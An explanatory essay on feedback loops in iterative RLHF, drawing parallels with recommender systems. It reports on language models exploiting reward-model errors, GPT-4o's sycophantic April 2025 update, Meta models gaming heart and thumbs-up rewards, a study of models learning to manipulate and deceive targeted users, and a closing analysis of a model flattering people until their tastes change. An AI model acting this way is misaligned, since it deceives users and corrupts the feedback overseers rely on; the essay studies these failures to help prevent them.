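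Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the general failure, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors or comes too late to help. By the time retraining has lowered the score of one kind of overrated answer, the language model may be producing another kind on which the reward model has little data.

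In a more complicated simulation, the language model's output was a list of ten numbers, and the true utility again had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, which trained on the latest 50 outputs. Over 4,000 rounds of standard training, the outputs first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Two changes helped:

- **A larger reward model.** With two layers of 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared.
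- **A complete memory.** When the small reward model kept training on every output since the start, the outputs came close to the peak. Increasing its memory from one output to 500 did not reliably help.

Collapse is therefore most likely when the reward model is too limited to represent the true utility, and discarding old data can make the collapse worse. The restaurant recommenders described earlier had a similar weakness because they trained only on recent visits.

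### The term that standard training leaves out

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the language model and φ for those in the reward model. J(θ, φ) is the average score of the language model's answers, minus the penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour. Retraining fits the reward model to the answers that the language model currently writes, so its result depends on θ and can be written φ*(θ). After retraining, the language model's objective has the value F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). A small change in θ affects this value in two ways:

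dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which gives the effect of different answers on the score if the reward model stays as it is. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term. It multiplies the effect of different answers on the next reward model by the effect of that reward model on the score. They show that

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

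where L is the loss that retraining minimises and H is its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as φ moves away from the best fit. Where the curvature is low, a small change in the answers can move the reward model a long way.

Standard iterative RLHF uses only the first term. It is myopic in the sense described in the previous section, but the later effect it ignores is on the reward model rather than on a person.

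The second term makes a large difference in the example about detail. If the language model writes answers with detail y, retraining eventually sets w to U(y) / y, so the score becomes w × y = U(y), which is the true value. A language model that takes retraining into account therefore maximises U(y) − 0.1y². Its best choice is y ≈ 1.94, where the true value is almost 10. It no longer exploits the reward model, even though the reward model is as crude as before.

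Gauthier and colleagues describe the missing term in two ways that seem to conflict. They say that it gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overestimating them. They also say that a language model trained with it would discount overestimated answers and so correct errors. The paper does not discuss the conflict directly, but the simplified formula that it uses in practice resolves most of it:

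correction = −(score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to retraining on that answer)

The bonus goes to answers whose scores will rise when the reward model trains on them. If people judge honestly, retraining raises the scores of underrated answers, which therefore get the bonus, and lowers the scores of overrated answers, which get a penalty.

Suppose one answer has a true value of 2 and a score of 5, and another has a true value of 6 and a score of 4.5. Standard training favors the first because its score is higher. If retraining on an answer closes a tenth of the gap between its score and its true value, the first score will fall by 0.3 and the second will rise by 0.15. Adding five times these changes to the current scores gives 3.5 and 5.25, so the second answer now ranks higher.

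The two descriptions agree here because the simplified formula includes only an answer's effect on its own score. The exact term includes the answer's effect on the scores of everything the language model writes. Training the reward model on a few excellent formal answers might raise the scores of all formal answers, including poor ones, and this would register as a gain in the exact term. When people report true values and the reward model can shift all its scores by a constant, such errors average out to zero over the answers the reward model trains on, so the language model can't gain by inflating them. This guarantee doesn't hold for comparisons, which most developers use, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores.

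### A test on a small Llama model

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the correction to the language model's training, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The simplified correction avoids inverting H, which would be impractical for a large model, but it requires the true value of every answer. Developers don't have these values, and if they did, they could train on them directly. A second version of FPO estimates the correction by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, this version treats the answer as overrated.

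The experiment compared standard RLHF with FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. Training lasted 500 rounds, with one prompt in each. In each round, the model wrote eight answers. Standard RLHF selected the answer with the highest score, while FPO used the corrected score. The model trained to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model then trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer.

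A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for human judges and favored answers whose wording it assigned a higher probability. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
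| FPO with estimated correction against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against FPO with estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The figure of 63.2 per cent overstates the method's advantage, because that version consulted the simulated judge about all eight answers before choosing one, while standard RLHF had only the reward model's scores. The version with an estimated correction is a fairer test, and its advantage is small. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029; a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run.

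The choice of simulated judge may also matter. The judge favoured wording to which the original model assigned high probability, so part of the gain could come from staying closer to that model. In some published examples, the version with true preferences declined to answer questions that the standard model got right, such as which Gulf state has a name beginning with "United". Qwen's instructions were to penalise confident falsehoods, so caution probably helped. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three models scored about 49 per cent.

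Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair. Their mathematics also assumes that the retraining loss has a single best solution, but this assumption failed at every point they checked in the ten-number simulation. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction there as one that used the full curvature.

### Reweighting old comparisons

FPO changes how the language model trains. Ackermann and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns from comparisons it already has, using a close counterpart of inverse propensity weighting. The comparisons come from the initial model, π₁, but developers want a reward model that is accurate on the answers of the current model, πᵢ. For a comparison between answers a and b, the weight is

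weight = [πᵢ(a) × πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)]

This is the ratio the YouTube team used, with two items instead of one. The probability that a person prefers a to b would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it would cancel, as long as people's preferences do not depend on which model wrote the answers.

Developers first run RLHF as usual until the language model stops improving. Then, without needing anyone to judge new answers, they weight the old comparisons, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the language model.

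The probabilities are much easier to obtain than they were at YouTube, where engineers had to train part of a network to estimate them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A developer who has kept the model that wrote the answers can calculate this exactly. Every possible answer also has a probability above zero, so the positivity condition holds, at least formally. The calculation isn't possible when the answers being compared came from unknown models, a limitation Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge.

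They tested the method on summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The table gives the share of summaries that the reward model rated above a reference summary.

| Language model | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

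On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 percentage points.

The weights have high variance, for the same reason as in trajectory weighting. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the current model makes each token of a 50-token answer 10 per cent more likely than the initial model did, the ratio for that answer is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The weight for a comparison between two such answers is the product of their ratios, almost 13,800. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight becomes 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many comparisons.

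To remedy this, they flatten the weights by raising each one to a small power. In the main language experiments the power was 0.001, which turns a weight of 13,800 into about 1.01 and a weight of a million into 1.014. A second adjustment brings the weights even closer to 1. The reward model therefore trains almost as it would have without any weighting.

Much of the improvement seems to come from another part of the method. Standard RLHF penalises the language model for moving away from the initial model, whereas Ackermann and colleagues penalise it for moving away from the model as it was at the start of each round. In a separate set of single runs on the smallest Pythia model, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7 per cent. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't require reweighting. The remaining 4 points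 may come from reweighting, but results for this model typically varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

The best evidence for the weighting itself comes from a toy problem in which each action is a pair of numbers. When Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible in three rounds, while standard training stalled. This suggests that the principle is sound when the weights are manageable. Exact propensities are less useful for long answers, because many answers with a probability above zero will never appear in a dataset of realistic size. If the initial model never wrote a 300-word summary in practice, reweighting the data cannot show that people dislike such summaries.

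### An irrelevant habit over five rounds

New judgements can supply evidence that old ones lack, but a comparison records only which answer a person preferred, not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a model's better answers also have an irrelevant trait. They deliberately trained a model to have this pattern. In the main experiment, the trait was the use of a particular word.

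Most of the judgements came from another language model, which ranked answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41 per cent of the comparisons, only the preferred answer had the trait, while in 0.1 per cent only the rejected answer had it. Human judgements showed a similar imbalance, of 36 to 1.3 per cent. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, the AI judge usually preferred the one without the word. The reward model trained on its judgements nevertheless gave higher scores to answers containing the word, and the share of such answers rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent after reinforcement learning.

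Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterative RLHF to see whether retraining would remove the trait. After each round, they had the best-performing model answer 2,560 new prompts and added comparisons of its answers to the existing data. They trained a new reward model on all the data, then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model.

The trait spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth. Once nearly every answer had the trait, both answers in a new comparison usually had it, so the trait could no longer explain which one was preferred. The new comparisons also diluted the 5,120 original ones, which made up only a third of the data by the fifth round. If the trait never distinguished the two answers in an added comparison, the share of all comparisons in which only the preferred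 answer had it would have fallen from 41 to about 14 per cent.

Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The initial model seldom wrote answers that were both good and free of the trait, so it was hard to encourage quality without also encouraging the trait. The new comparisons helped little because they came from models that nearly always showed the trait. Restarting from the initial model probably mattered too. If training had continued from a model that showed the trait in nearly every answer, a reward model that neither rewarded nor penalized the trait would have done little to remove it.

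The trait can spread even when nothing is wrong with the reward model. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that slightly disfavoured the word when answers were otherwise similar. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers still increased the trait, because the answers that had it really were better. When they trained a version of the model whose answers were equally good with and without the trait, the trait did not spread. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and unwanted traits.

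### When users choose the training data

A similar loop can arise without a reward model. People post a chatbot's answers online or add its code to their projects, and some of this text enters the training data for the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on the outputs people keep is a form of reinforcement learning.

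The proof starts from REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a model in the direction of

average of R(y) × ∇log π(y)

where R(y) is the reward for output y, and ∇log π(y) is the change to the model that would most increase the log probability of writing y. Let R be 1 if a person kept the output and 0 if they discarded it. The discarded outputs then contribute nothing. If people kept N₊ of N outputs, the expression becomes

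(N₊ / N) × average of ∇log π(y) over the kept outputs

Training a model to imitate the outputs people kept moves it in the same direction as REINFORCE, but without scaling the step by the fraction kept. If people kept 200 of 1,000 outputs, the REINFORCE step would be a fifth as large as the imitation step. A developer who trains a model to imitate what people kept is therefore training it to produce whatever people keep, even though nobody wrote this down as a goal.

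The match is exact for the first step of training on the current model's own outputs. If the data also include an older model's outputs, Corrêa and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds when each of those outputs gets an extra weight, which is the older model's probability of producing it divided by the current model's. Outputs that were common from the older model but are rare from the current one get large weights, which pulls the new model back towards the old one.

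Popularity amplification occurs even if people's preferences never change. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a plain style and half in an enthusiastic style, and people share 2 per cent of the plain answers and 6 per cent of the enthusiastic ones. Enthusiastic answers then make up 75 per cent of the shared answers. If the next model reproduces that mixture and people share at the same rates, the figure rises to 90 per cent, then to 96 per cent after another round. Dividing each shared answer's weight by the probability that the model used its style would keep the figure at 75 per cent in every round.

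Corrêa and colleagues tested the loop with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on planning puzzles. A program took the place of users by checking whether each plan worked. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles and then trained on correct solutions from that generation and earlier ones. On puzzles about stacking blocks, the original model solved an average of 52, and the fifth generation solved 154. When the training solutions were not selected for correctness, the fifth generation solved only 79, despite training on 4,017 examples instead of 356. With selection, the number of solved puzzles also rose by 401 per cent on a task about planning routes for Mars rovers and by 196 per cent on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

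The improvement depended on a nearly perfect judge, a program that kept only plans that worked. When several plans solved the same puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest, a preference that the proof's reward of 0 or 1 doesn't include. People share answers for many reasons besides correctness, such as finding them funny or agreeing with them. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the resulting reward could work against a model's safety training. This might happen if people were especially keen to share the answers that safety training is meant to prevent.

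Weighting would be hard to apply to this kind of data. Text collected from the web is seldom labeled with the model that wrote it, so developers can't calculate how likely that model was to write it. They also can't count the answers that people read and discarded, because nobody posted them.

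## Where does the comparison with recommenders hold, and where does it fail?

A recommender learns from its own users, who choose from a fixed catalogue. Neither has to be true of a language model. Some of the differences protect language models from the problems recommenders have had, and others make those problems harder to fix.

### Paid judges

Most RLHF data come from paid raters. A company gives them guidelines and assigns them pairs of answers to compare, many from conversations that are not their own. A rater who compares two answers has seen both, so the result doesn't have the ambiguity of a missing click, which may only mean that the user never saw the item. Raters also spend less time with the model, at least at work, than someone who talks to it every evening, so it is less likely to shape their tastes.

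But expert raters who follow a company's guidelines can have different priorities from everyday users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Relying on raters makes it less likely that the model has changed the tastes of the people judging it, but more likely that their tastes differed from users' from the start.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, provides some evidence on whether raters' judgements change. It describes 15 generations of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with trained annotators as the main source of reward. One reward model, trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024, picked the preferred answer 61 per cent of the time on that month's live-chat comparisons, but only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, about chance, on batches from the next three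 months.

The later conversations and answers were probably different, and the old reward model had no evidence about them. A change in the annotators' tastes is a less likely explanation, because a reward model that also trained on the later batches got 64 per cent of the September comparisons right. If the annotators had reversed their preferences, the later data should have made that model worse at predicting their earlier preferences. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a large reward model could learn one set of preferences for old answers and another for new ones.

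### Tasks with a checkable answer

When a program checks the answer, the reward doesn't depend on people's tastes. A proof checker returns the same result for a proof no matter how many proofs people have read. Changing tastes are then no longer a problem, but missing evidence still is, because a model learns nothing from a solution it never tries.

Practice on easier tasks can reduce that problem. In the planning experiment from the previous section, Corrêa and colleagues found that the original model's successful plans for stacking blocks mostly had 20 steps or fewer. The fifth generation, which had trained on earlier successes, found many plans with up to 35.

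Few conversations have a checkable answer, so much of what a chatbot learns still depends on which people the company asks to judge its answers. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge how engaging the answers in the same pairs were. Reward models trained on these judgements agreed with a single randomly chosen annotator only about 60 per cent of the time, and 71 to 73 per cent of the time on pairs where all three annotators had agreed.

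### Holding the model still

Developers can break the feedback loop by training the reward model once and then freezing it. People's later judgements then never reach the training data, so training doesn't reward the language model for changing them. But a frozen reward model can't adapt when people's tastes change for good reasons, which is the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. It can also quickly become useless for new conversations, as Meta's September reward model shows.

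RLHF usually includes another restraint, a penalty for departing from a reference model. If the reference is fixed, the penalty keeps pulling outputs back towards those of the same model. But some developers update the reference between rounds, as Ackermann and colleagues did. Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial model and later versions.

Suppose the penalty allows a phrase to become at most twice as common as it is in the reference model. If the reference stays fixed, a phrase that starts in 1 per cent of answers can never exceed 2 per cent. If each round's model becomes the next reference, the phrase could reach 64 per cent after six rounds.

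Even a fixed reference limits only changes in the model. A model that never changes can still influence the people who talk to it every day. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty for recommenders instead applies to changes in users' tastes.

### No list of unseen answers

Exploration is harder for a language model than for a recommender. A music service can explore by recommending a neglected album from its catalogue, but a language model has no list of answers to pick from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Developers can make the model's sampling more random, but this mostly produces variations on what it already writes.

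An annotator can write an answer that the model didn't offer, but a listener can't record an album that a music service didn't offer. Meta's annotators rewrote poor answers, and the company also drew candidate answers from several models, including larger ones that it never released.

The characters in Meta's product do form a catalogue, so Nie and colleagues could use a familiar remedy. They capped each character at 3 per cent of the conversations in the training sample, which stops a few popular characters from dominating the data that shape all the others.

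### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot is most like a recommender when its developers train it on its own users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to win approval in harmful ways, and could target the few users on whom this worked while behaving well with everyone else. Companies have since reported what happened with real users.

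On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's fullest account of the causes is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

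OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial was weak evidence, because a model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in a trial that counts them.

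The incident shows a model learning to please people, but it isn't evidence that users' tastes changed. The full release lasted about three days before the rollback began, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of what users wanted before and after it. People may always have been inclined to reward flattery in the moment, even if they disliked it on reflection. The mistake was to rely too much on a thumbs-up as a sign of what they wanted.

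OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but it would help less if they came to enjoy it, because rewarding long-term satisfaction would then reward flattery too.

### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Han and colleagues explicitly drew on methods from recommenders to train Meta's AI assistant on one kind of reaction, the heart that users could put on an answer. About one answer in a thousand received one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28 per cent more of them, or about 1,280 per million answers instead of 1,000.

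It also said goodbye too often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the model sometimes repeated its farewell in successive turns. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. These changes occurred despite a penalty for departing from the original model. The reward model had learned to associate hearts with goodbyes, but saying goodbye early doesn't make people happier with the conversation.

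Nie and colleagues found much the same with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave them to clarifying questions, even useful ones. The researchers therefore used predicted thumbs-up ratings only as an extra score for selecting training examples and kept the annotators' preferences as the main reward.

They still ran into overoptimisation. A reward model trained on public users' conversations scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so 43.7 per cent of the time. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team then adopted a limit of 65 per cent for the reward model's win rate, treating anything higher as a warning.

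Old habits can also return when nothing rewards them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the new model copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. Reweighting people's judgements wouldn't fix this, so they also cleaned up the prompts.

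### Trials with assistants and their users

None of this shows whether assistants change the people who use them. Several randomised trials tested that in 2026, mostly in conversations about personal problems.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third. In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or roughly half a point by the fifth day. People also felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice.

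The third group's chatbot had no memory between sessions, so its higher ratings can't have come from learning about the people using it. People didn't become more generous in all their ratings either, because their ratings for the appropriateness of the answers stayed flat. They may have learned to use the chatbot better, or found the later topics more suitable. Every group used AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

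A shift like this would affect some kinds of training data more than others. If people became equally generous towards all answers, comparisons between two answers would stay the same, because they record only which one a person prefers. But thumbs-up rates would rise, and a developer might mistake this for an improvement in the model.

Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation, the closest counterpart to a recommender's tailoring, made no detectable difference to closeness, acceptance of impossible suggestions from the AI, or regret about sharing information. They also describe an earlier study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to a person mattered less than the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy.

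*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, carried out with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

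| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Overall, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. Little changed in the non-personal group, so a month of daily use was not enough by itself to shift preferences. But the results are self-reports, and no group went without AI. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mostly because they skipped surveys or conversations, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more than the rest did.

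Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of the stranger group. The paper presents this as evidence that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the difference seems to have come from talking to a stranger. Preference for AI fell from about 62 per cent in the stranger group, and rose by only 2 or 3 points from about 68 per cent in the AI group. However, the questions before and after the conversation were not quite identical.

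People's choices can also change without their tastes changing. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher than they had expected to. Some of them had probably underestimated it until they tried it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people discussed personal topics every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. In every group that used AI, people were more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70).

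The researchers found no significant differences between these two groups on many other measures, including intellectual humility, time spent with other people and how well people felt others understood them. People were also no more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after the neutral one. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme.

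These results suggest that assistants can shift some attitudes a little over a few weeks. Controlled trials of this kind typically last only weeks, as the survey *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, and that may be too short for lasting tastes to form. The evidence is also mostly about advice and emotional support, and a chatbot may have less influence on how people judge a summary or a piece of code.

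### The full circle

The recommender's whole problem would arise only if a model changed its users, their changed judgements entered the training data, and the next model learned from them. None of the studies described here shows all three steps together. The GPT-4o update and the experiment with hearts show users' reactions changing a model, and the trials show models changing some of their users' attitudes.

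Meta's chatbot characters are the closest match to a recommender, because the company repeatedly released a model, collected conversations and trained the next version on them. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long tests. But engagement can rise either because the chatbot improved or because it made people easier to engage. Choosing versions by engagement can favour those that make people easier to engage, even if nobody intends it, as with the ten myopic recommenders in an earlier section.

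Ibrahim and colleagues collected much of what a fuller test would need. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled chatbots in all three styles, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so flattery was already popular. To test whether exposure makes it more popular, researchers could offer the same choice to people who had spent months with different chatbots. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's judgements and see whether the resulting language models differed.

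### Anticipating a reward model and anticipating a person

As the previous section described, Gauthier and colleagues showed that if a language model looks ahead to its effect on the next reward model, it stops exploiting errors that retraining will correct. This works because the true value of each answer stays fixed. If people's tastes can change, looking ahead can have the opposite effect.

Suppose a model can write an honest answer or a flattering one. The numbers are invented, and the last column gives the score after people judge the answers and the reward model is retrained.

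| Answer | Score now | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering, if tastes are fixed | 7 | 5 |
| Flattering, if exposure makes people like flattery | 5 | 8 |

If people's tastes are fixed, the reward model overrates flattery at first, scoring it 7 and the honest answer 6. A myopic system therefore flatters, while a system that looks ahead to the score after retraining gives the honest answer, because the score for flattery will fall to 5. If exposure changes people's tastes, flattery starts at 5 and the honest answer at 6, so the myopic system gives the honest answer, while the system that looks ahead flatters people until they like it.

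In symbols, let y stand for the answers and h for people's tastes, and let U(y, h) be how highly people with those tastes value the answers. If h is fixed, a system that anticipates perfect retraining maximises U(y, h), which is what people actually want. If the answers also affect tastes, so that h depends on y, a small change in the answers changes the total by

∂U/∂y + (∂U/∂h) × (dh/dy)

The first term rewards answers that are better for people as they are, while the second rewards answers that change people so that they value those answers more.

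An answer's score can rise because the update corrected a mistake in the reward model or because people came to like the answer through exposure, and the rise alone doesn't show which happened. The practical version of Gauthier and colleagues' method treats a rise as a sign that the reward model had underrated the answer. That is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would reward the model that gave the answer for having changed people's preferences. This could not happen in the researchers' experiment, because the judge was a frozen copy of a language model.

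The danger is probably small when paid raters judge the system and it looks only one update ahead. It grows when the judges are daily users and training counts their satisfaction over months. A developer could still train the assistant to look further ahead but take judgements only from people who don't use it, so that changing its users would bring no reward. But those judges might not share the users' tastes, and they couldn't report a change that the users had good reason to welcome.
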